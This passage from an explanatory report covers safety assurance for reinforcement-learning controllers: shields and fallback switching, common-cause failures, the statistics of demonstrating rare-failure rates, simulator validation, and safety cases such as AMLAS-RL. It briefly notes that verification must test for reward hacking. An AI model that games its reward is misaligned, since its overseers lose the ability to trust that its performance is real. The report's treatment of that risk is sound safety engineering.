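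Their method had no violations in the main comparison on four simulated tasks. But one of these tasks was glucose control, which counted any level from 10 to 1,000 as safe. The normal fasting level on that scale was 138, so a patient could die well within those limits.

Blending also creates a new hazard. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal blend of the two commands steers straight at it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) consider blending hard to verify for this reason and prefer to switch fully from one controller to the other.

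Even a filter that does not reduce performance may have to intervene very often. A policy that trains behind a filter is unlikely to learn to avoid dangerous actions, because the filter prevents their consequences. If the policy proposes one dangerous action an hour and the filter misses one in 10,000, the system will have 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1. Developers should therefore count the filter's interventions, and penalise them in training if there are too many.

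### When the safeguard is too cautious

A safeguard that intervenes too often may make the system useless, and operators may be tempted to switch it off. Interventions can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

Classical shields are cautious because they try to exclude every possible accident. Allowing a small risk could make them less restrictive, but Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (May 2026) that a shield then cannot, in general, enforce the risk limit without interfering with some acceptable policies.

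Suppose a company tolerates one accident in 1,000 batches. Half its batches follow recipe A and half recipe B, and taking a certain shortcut causes an accident in one batch out of 500. A policy that takes the shortcut with only one of the recipes, whichever it is, has an acceptable overall risk of one in 1,000, but a policy that always takes it has twice the permitted risk.

Now the policy proposes the shortcut in a batch of recipe A. This batch doesn't show what the policy would do with recipe B. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy, but if it permits the shortcut for both recipes, it can't enforce the limit.

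Heck and colleagues address this by choosing, for instance by permitting the shortcut with A but never with B. Their shields start by permitting only the safest actions, then add exceptions based on recorded or ongoing operation, as long as the worst policy they would permit stays within the limit. The table shows results for simulated policies that pursued reward without regard to safety.

| Task | Risk limit | Risk without a shield | Actions permitted by the classical shield | Actions permitted by the new shield | Risk with the new shield |
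|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Slippery corridor | 20% | 12.5% | 2% | 97% | 12.5% |
| Drone delivery | 1% | 24% | 21% | 22% | 1% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24% | 21% | 66% | 20% |

In the second row, the policy already met the limit, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions, while the new shield blocked very few. In the last row, an older kind of probabilistic shield, which evaluates each action separately, allowed every action and left the risk at 24%, above the limit.

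The benefit shrinks as the limit becomes stricter. At 1%, the new shield permitted hardly more drone actions than the classical one, and an industrial limit might be one in 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. In three of the four rows, the new shield let the policy use the entire risk allowance, so even a small error in those probabilities could push the real risk over the limit.

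### When it switches too late

Jäger and colleagues tried to make Simplex less cautious by adapting the recoverable region to the road ahead. Their wheeled robot had to stay within one metre of its path. For each range of curvature, they calculated in advance where the fallback could recover, which took about 100 minutes per fallback controller. During operation, the decision module combined only the regions for the curves coming up. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control period.

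The switch was tested on a policy whose steering had been deliberately reversed. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the calculation, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, so by the time the module switched, the robot had already left the region from which it could recover.

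Predicting further ahead solved the problem in their tests. With ten periods, three of 129 interventions still ended in a violation, all with a design that switches between two fallbacks to recover faster. With 15 periods (0.75 seconds), none of 70 did, and the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. Seventy successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover the longer prediction, because it is a margin they found by experiment. Jäger and colleagues want to include the missing physics in the calculation instead.

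Switching earlier had a similar effect in Cao and colleagues' quadrotor task. There were 54 violations on average when the Simplex switch triggered at the edge of the recoverable region, and none when it triggered at a margin of 0.75. But the earlier switch left the policy much less room to act and intervened more often.

### When one fault defeats both controllers

If the policy and the filter share a sensor, such as a thermometer in the reactor, one fault in that sensor can make both fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several protections at once.

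Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

Now suppose 5% of the policy's mistakes come from a sensor fault that also blinds the filter. These alone contribute

10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour

which is 50 times as many. Improving the filter's software would barely change the total.

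The usual remedy is a separate sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar alongside a camera. Two cameras of the same model would both fail in low sun. The filter also needs its own power supply and computer, because a single power cut could otherwise stop both the filter and the policy.

Flaws shared by a policy and its safeguard can be harder to notice in software. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned model that both proposes actions and scores them can make the same error in both steps, because both rely on the same data and internal representation. A predictive filter that uses the policy's training simulator has the same problem, because the filter and the policy both inherit the simulator's errors.

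### When the filter is on the far side of the network

A filter on the same remote server as the policy receives old readings and sends late commands. Suppose a reading takes 0.15 seconds to reach the server and the reply takes another 0.15. If the reading shows a gap of 25 metres and the filter orders an emergency stop, the car travels 4.5 metres between the reading and the order's arrival. It then has 20.5 metres left but needs 21 to stop. If the connection fails, the car has no filter.

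Designers could add the delay to the filter's model, but they would have to assume a maximum delay, which the network may exceed. The filter, its sensors and the fallback therefore belong in the car, like the braking function. The policy can stay on the server, because the filter checks each command against the car's current state just before the car executes it, and so rejects a late command that has become dangerous.

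### Does a trusted fallback exist?

Every design needs at least one action that remains safe when the policy is wrong. How easily engineers can provide it depends on the process being controlled.

| System | Possible fallback | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | A separate system stops the feed and starts emergency cooling. | Unreacted ingredient already in the vessel can keep reacting. |
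| Insulin pump | The pump returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm. | Insulin already in the body keeps working. |
| Ventilator | The machine uses settings chosen by a clinician. | The settings may suit the patient only for a short time. |
| Car in a city | The car brakes to a stop. | On a motorway or a level crossing, a stationary car is a hazard. |
| Aircraft | A conventional autopilot or a pilot takes over. | The aircraft still has to fly on and land. |
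| Train | The protection system applies the emergency brake. | It may not detect a person on the track, and a burning train shouldn't stop in a tunnel. |

Process plants and railways are best placed to rely on an independent safeguard because they already have protective systems with a long record. Road vehicles can respond to many hazards by braking, but a fallback that has to take the vehicle safely off a motorway must detect other traffic, so it again depends on unproven perception.

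If no single fallback is always safe, designers can provide several, along with a component that selects between them. An unmanned aircraft might hold its height if it loses its connection, fly to a landing site if its battery runs low, and open a parachute if a motor fails. Each fallback needs its own recoverable region, and the selecting component becomes part of the safety function.

Sepsis treatment has no comparable automatic fallback, because the best doses are uncertain. A filter could still cap the dose or limit how fast it changes. A doctor is the fallback for the remaining decisions, so the policy should stay advisory.

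## How much testing would show that the system is safe enough?

In Jäger and colleagues' robot tests, the safeguard with the longest look-ahead worked in all 70 of its interventions, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 25. Any test without failures leaves some doubt, though a longer one leaves less. Showing that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours would take centuries of testing on a single controller. The faster methods all replace some of those hours with assumptions.

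### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The probability that it runs for n hours without a dangerous failure is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

This equals 0.05 when λn is about 3. A system with a higher rate would have more than a 95% chance of failing during the test. If the test has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

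−ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Claim: dangerous failures are rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| one in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

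A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the second claim would take one unit 541 years.

Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test. Engineers need about 300 successful demands to show that the reactor's trip fails less than once in 100 demands, and a test rig might produce those in a week. This is another reason to give the safety function to a separate trip instead of the policy.

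The bound also assumes that the test resembles real use and that someone notices every dangerous failure. Three million hours of steady running at 175 °C would reveal little about how the policy starts a batch.

### What fleets and updates change

If the policy is frozen, 1,000 controllers run the same network, so their hours can be added together. They would reach 3 million hours in 125 days. But a test that starts in May would end before winter, and any valves installed for it would be only about four months old by then. If all 1,000 reactors make the same product in the same way, the policy also encounters far fewer situations than the total hours would imply.

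Strictly speaking, a software update returns the count of hours to zero, because the earlier hours tested a different policy. If the company updates the fleet every month, each version runs for about 730,000 hours, which supports an upper limit of about four failures per million hours. After ten years the fleet would have run for 88 million hours in total, but no single version would have run long enough to show a rate below one failure per million hours.

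To count test hours from the old version toward the new one, the developers would have to show that the update changed little. They could run both versions on the same recorded readings and examine every difference in output. Showing that little changed is hard after retraining, which can alter the network's output for any input.

### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody could show before deployment that complex software met the strictest safety targets, such as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft.

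Developers usually test software and fix each fault that appears. In one command and control system, the total running time in tests rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

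They then considered a system that passes its test without any failures. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that the system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, has to be almost certain before the test that the system is that reliable.

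That belief could come from the developer's past work. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no other knowledge, its probability of succeeding on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the new system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini also considered formal proofs and independently written versions of the software. They concluded that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to reach the strictest targets.

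Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists. They mention American telephone switches, which had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But operators learned this from years of using many copies, and the argument is about what anyone can show before release.

Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that testing is then limited by how far we can trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result was correct. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit, because the available evidence differs between systems.

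*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes as astonishing the continued disagreement among users of IEC 61508 about what reliability a developer can claim for following the standard's recommended practices. According to the paper, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

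The argument is at least as strong for RL policies, because few have been in service long enough to justify confidence in their safety before testing.

### The mileage calculation for cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. For comparison, they used the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

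| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no such harm | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the first figure for deaths and about 500 years for the last. The last row comes from the formula

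n = λ_car × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ_human − λ_car))²

The 1.645 sets the 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements take a very large number of miles to prove. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, demonstrating the improvement would take 215 billion miles.

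Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. Many injuries go unreported, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

### What Waymo's fleet had shown by 2026

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 test cars, but a commercial service can have thousands. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, and the company was adding about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

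Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million required if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in spring 2027 at its current pace. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for cars on city streets. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

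The evidence on injuries is much stronger. El Español reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Random variation in a count of 182 is only about 26 either way, so luck can't explain the difference. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths reportedly fell by 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, still far below 58.

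The comparison might still be unfair, especially as the figures are Waymo's own. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's.

Empty cars may also distort the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Airbag deployments depend much less on whether anyone is in the car. Per million miles up to December 2025, Waymo counted 0.28 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, compared with 1.63 for human drivers. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

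In an independent study covering about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports, however, that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate.

Some critics say that comparing new, well-equipped cars with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This criticism weakens the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a similar car, but it doesn't change the number of people injured.

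The record supports the claim that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same streets. It is weaker evidence about the next software version, because Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. Separating them would leave less data for each, so the company relies on a separate safety case to approve a new version. The record also can't show how the cars would perform in heavy snow, which is rare in these cities. The reduction in injuries also varies between situations, which the average doesn't show. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 44% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

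### Making rare events common

Importance sampling, which hospital researchers use to evaluate policies from old records, can also speed up simulated tests. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real life, then give those results less weight to compensate.

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump loses pressure in one batch in 10,000, and the policy fails in one of every 50 such batches. The failure rate is two per million batches, so observing 100 failures would take about 50 million ordinary simulated batches. If testers make the pump lose pressure in half of all batches, they can expect 100 failures in only 10,000. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

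100 × 0.0002/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per batch

The test is 5,000 times shorter, but the testers need to know how often the pump loses pressure. If it does so in one batch in 1,000, the real failure rate is ten times the estimate. The testers also have to choose the right condition to exaggerate. If an unrelated fault causes a failure in one batch in 100,000, such failures are five times as common as those caused by pressure loss, but a test of 10,000 batches has only about a 10% chance of including one.

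Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*. They simulated drivers cutting in front of an automated car and reported a speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 times. The result depends on their statistical model of how people change lanes and covers only lane-change encounters.

Choosing by hand what to exaggerate becomes difficult with more vehicles and longer encounters. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. Ordinary RL works poorly for this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving, without biasing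 the estimated crash rate.

The absence of bias depends on their model of normal driving, which they built from recorded traffic. They also tested a real car on test tracks, but the traffic around it was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often the car's sensors would miss a real vehicle.

Adversarial search looks for the conditions in which a policy fails. A simple search can find a dangerous fault quickly, as Bak and Tran's backward search did for ACAS Xu, but finding one failure doesn't show how often such failures happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, combined the search with importance sampling to estimate that rate for RL policies in simulated driving and humanoid control. They used earlier, weaker versions of each policy, which failed more often, to learn where to search. The method found failures in minutes or hours instead of days.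 It works well only if the final policy fails in situations similar to those where the weaker versions failed, so the search could miss a weakness that appears late in training.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Engineers may have good reasons to trust a policy before testing begins, such as a proof or the record of a similar system. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them count this evidence without specifying a probability for every possible failure rate. They state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

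Suppose engineers have a confidence of θ that the reactor policy's rate is at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. They want to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 10⁻⁶. In the least favourable case, a good policy has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ and a bad one has a rate just above 10⁻⁶, which is the hardest kind of bad policy to detect. After n clean hours, their confidence is at least

θe^(−10⁻⁷n) / (θe^(−10⁻⁷n) + (1 − θ)e^(−10⁻⁶n))

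| Confidence before the test | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

The amount of testing the Bayesian method needs depends on the prior confidence. With a prior confidence of 90%, it needs little more than a quarter of the 3 million hours from the zero-failure bound, but with 50% it needs slightly more than 3 million. The Bayesian result gives the probability that the tested system is good, whereas the zero-failure bound limits how often a bad system would pass the test.

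The risk in the last row is that engineers could talk themselves into 95% confidence and skip the test, so an independent assessor should examine the prior evidence as closely as the test results.

### How to check a simulator

Simulated hours can reveal only the failures that the simulator can produce. The real failure rate has two parts:

λ = λ_included + λ_omitted

Suppose the reactor policy completes 3 million simulated hours and 3,000 real hours without a dangerous failure. The simulated hours limit the rate of dangerous failures from causes the simulator models to about one in a million hours. If the simulator doesn't model sticking valves, only the real hours test for failures caused by them, and this limits the rate of those failures to about one in 1,000 hours. The limit on the total rate is therefore still about one in 1,000 hours, and another million simulated hours would hardly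 change it.

Engineers can check a simulator in several stages:

1. They measure parts of the plant separately, such as how quickly the real valve opens, and compare them with the model.
2. They replay the commands from real batches that nobody used to build the simulator, and compare the temperatures.
3. They write down the simulator's predictions for new experiments near the safety limits, then run the experiments.
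4. They compare how often near misses occur. If the simulator predicts that four batches in 100 will exceed 180 °C and the plant has 11, the simulator is probably too mild. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.
5. They try to reproduce known accidents at similar plants.

The team has to repeat some of these checks whenever retraining changes how the policy runs the plant. Replaying old batches isn't enough, because the new policy may take the reactor into states that the old controller avoided.

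The program that counts failures needs checking too. If it reads the simulated thermometer instead of the true simulated temperature, it will miss every overheated batch when the thermometer is stuck at a normal reading.

Nobody can check a simulator against a hazard that no one has thought of. The National Academies describe a similar problem with detectors for unfamiliar situations. The detectors' estimated error rates are valid only if the unfamiliar cases in the test are representative of future ones, and no one can test this before deployment.

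### Testing for lost messages and testing for hazards

| | Communication test | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| What testers vary | Delay, jitter and message loss | Everything that could make the hazard more likely, including equipment faults, the surroundings, people's behaviour and the network |
| What they measure | The average task score | The number of dangerous events |
| How much they need | Often a few hundred runs per network condition | About 3 divided by the tolerable rate, with no dangerous events |

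The CALF experiments show why the sample sizes differ so much. On degraded Wi-Fi, policies with network-aware training scored 286 points more than policies with ordinary training. CartPole scores lie between 0 and 500, so their standard deviation can't exceed 250, and the standard error of an average over 500 independent episodes is at most about 11 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the episodes came from only ten policies for each kind of training, but a few hundred episodes can still detect a difference this large.

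Suppose all 500 episodes had ended without the pole falling. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/500, or 0.6% per episode. At ten seconds an episode, that is about two failures an hour. To show a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours, the testers would need 108 million episodes without a fall.

Some runs can serve both purposes. A team testing a delivery robot on a bad network could also count collisions and near misses with almost no extra work. If collisions are most frequent when the network drops several messages in a row, the hazard test should include more of those gaps and weight them by how often they occur on the real network.

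## How is the evidence combined, judged and kept valid?

By the end of development, the reactor's engineers might have a hazard analysis, a proof about the cooling valve, a tested safeguard and millions of simulated hours. They still have to explain why all this makes the reactor safe enough to run. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, mentions a safety case for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents.

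### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three basic parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most arguments also depend on assumptions. A small part of the reactor's safety case might look like this:

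- Claim: the reactor reaches 195 °C in at most one batch in 100,000.
- Argument: the policy lets the temperature reach 185 °C at most once in ten years, and the protection system then fails at most one time in 20. At 500 batches a year, multiplying these two figures gives the limit in the claim.
- Evidence: simulated batches, plant records and tests of the protection system.
- Assumptions: the policy and the protection system share no sensors, and the cooling water stays between 5 and 25 °C.

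If the two systems do share a thermometer, the multiplication is wrong even though every test report is accurate.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where rectangles represent claims, circles represent evidence, and diamonds mark claims that still need support. The diagram can expose gaps, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that teams sometimes draw it only to document decisions they have already made.

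### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It was designed for supervised learning, and in July 2025 Imrie and colleagues adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL. Each stage of the method produces part of the argument and the evidence for that part.

| Stage | What the team does | What changes for RL |
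|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into requirements for the policy | They overlap more with the requirements for the whole system. |
| 3. Data management | Specifies what the component will learn from and how to test it | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace three fixed datasets. |
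| 4. Model learning | Trains one or more candidates and selects the best | The development log has to include the reward and any cost function. |
| 5. Verification | Has an independent team test the selected candidate | The tests look beyond the reward, including for reward hacking. |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the component inside the complete system and logs its errors | The log has to cover sequences of states. |

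The third stage changes most, because an RL policy generates much of its data by acting. In supervised learning, the team can check before training whether the data match the operating domain (relevance), are correct (accuracy), include enough of each kind of case (balance) and cover the whole domain (completeness). In RL, the team applies these four tests to the simulator and the training plan instead. For the reactor, completeness would require the simulator to include pump failures, and balance would require training to include them often enough for the policy to learn a response.

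The independent team keeps its verification plan from the developers, which stops them from training the policy to pass those particular tests. However, the reward that the developers design in stage 4 influences which states the policy visits, and so affects the data properties that the team assessed in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on their simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal within 250 time steps, before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in zones that could damage the cargo. The developers ran 1,000 internal tests. The verification team then ran 500 missions with random positions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 runs to build a simplified Markov model for probabilistic model checking.

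| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded from these results that the vehicle generally met its requirements but missed the first two near the obstacle, and they sent the design back to stage 3. Only the test designed to look for problems found any, which is a good reason to have a separate verification team.

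That team now needs new tests for the next version, because once the developers know about the starts near the obstacle, they can train for them.

### Do the numbers support the conclusions?

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate in the internal tests is

0.602 ± 1.96 × √(0.602 × 0.398/1,000) = 0.602 ± 0.030

The true rate could therefore be from about 57% to 63%. To show with 95% confidence that it was above 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes in 1,000 missions instead of 602. The evidence of failure near the obstacle is also weak, because with only 250 missions the interval around 57.6% is about 6 points either way and so includes 60%.

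Near the obstacle, the vehicle spent an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, so some missions must have exceeded the limit of 20. Elsewhere the average was 15.94, but that doesn't prove that every mission stayed within the limit. If a quarter of the missions spent 64 steps in unsafe zones and the others spent none, the average would be 16. The team should have reported how many missions exceeded the limit.

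The collision requirement has the best support, at least for random missions. With 27 collisions in 500 missions, the interval runs from about 3% to 7%. The internal figure of 7.56% can't be exact, because 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 missions.

Two formulas in the paper are also wrong as printed. The definitions use state 2 for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the formal requirements swap them. Taken literally, they would be met only if at least 60% of missions ended in a collision and at most 10% succeeded. The reward formula subtracts −10 for a collision, which would add ten points. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so these are probably mistakes in the paper and not in the program. An assessor would still have to check the code, because a model checker can give a correct result for a requirement that was written wrongly.

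All four sets of results also come from the same simulator, so the agreement between testing and model checking is weak evidence of how a physical vehicle would behave. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the study with a real robot.

### Four other approaches

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a safety argument for controllers that keep learning while in use. The controller should always be operating in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. If the reactor policy learned every night, each update would be a change of configuration, and someone would have to show that it introduced no new hazardous behaviour. The paper sets out the structure of the argument but does not supply the evidence for these four conditions.

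Sivakumar's safety case covers an existing system, a small Quanser model car with an RL policy for crossing a junction without traffic lights. It used three of the six AMLAS stages and contained ten documents and three arguments. Companies often keep their safety cases confidential, so a published example is useful, but the evidence in this one is thin. One requirement says the car must perform as expected in every situation it may meet at the junction. The evidence for this is the original developers' results, with four scenarios described. If the car can go in three directions, and each of three other cars has one of two driving styles and one of five speeds, there are already 3 × 10³ = 3,000 combinations.

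Sivakumar also wrote the requirements after the car had passed its developers' tests. One requires the car to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, which would permit a crash in one crossing out of 25. A threshold chosen after the car has passed its tests is a much weaker test than one chosen before training.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to develop reusable templates for AI safety cases. They mainly address generative AI, and their worked example is a system that evaluates government tenders, so some of their concerns don't apply to a frozen reactor policy with a handful of inputs. Their point about updates does apply. Retraining can invalidate evidence, so the safety case has to record which version each piece of evidence describes. They also observe that many AI claims are comparative, such as "no worse than the existing system". For the reactor, that claim would be worth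 little unless someone had already shown that the old controller was safe.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents another framework, SAFE-RL, for small drones and demonstrates it on three applications.

### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

A British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's later review called the document "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which people spend their time arguing that a system is safe and neglect the work of making it safe.

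Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. A team that must show the reactor is safe will look for successful batches. The regulator may then adopt the same thinking instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

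Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases. They reject others, including the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. That claim is false as a general rule, but it describes the Quanser case. They also point out that people could ask whether any safety activity works and justifies its cost.

In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs wouldn't suffer from the same bias. The question is fair, because engineers working through a checklist can also see what they hope to see, but it shows only that the alternatives may share the problem.

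The practical remedy is to pay someone to argue the opposite. For the reactor, a second team with access to the simulator and a budget for its own tests could try to show that the policy is dangerous. The safety case should include any of the team's objections that remain unanswered. In the AMLAS-RL example, the starts near the obstacle served this purpose on a small scale.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes another common criticism, that safety cases don't express how confident a reader should be. Some researchers calculate a numerical confidence for the whole argument. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and the team is 95% confident in each, the overall confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, provided the claims are independent. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. *An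 Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

A persuasive safety case is also easy to write. Sivakumar had GPT-4, a 2023 language model, write safety cases for three systems from short descriptions. Human raters found the safety cases moderately or mostly reasonable, although the model had not tested anything. Assessors should spend more time on the evidence than on how well the argument reads.

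### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions can't be checked until the controller is in use. The reactor's safety case assumes that the policy triggers the protection system at most once in ten years. At that rate, the probability of two or more triggers in the first year is

1 − e^(−0.1)(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005

If two occur, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, even if the protection worked both times and nobody was hurt. The company should then restrict or withdraw the policy until it has recalculated the risk.

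Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, which warn of danger earlier. For the reactor, useful leading indicators would be the numbers of batches above 180 °C, safeguard interventions and departures from the operating domain. Each needs a limit and an agreed response before the policy is released, because otherwise people will be tempted to explain away the first month of bad results.

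Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions about each learned component in a specification with its own version number. Engineers would update this specification along with the policy, its training data and its operating domain. If a plant started using warmer cooling water, they could then find every claim that depends on the old temperature range.

### Reporting incidents

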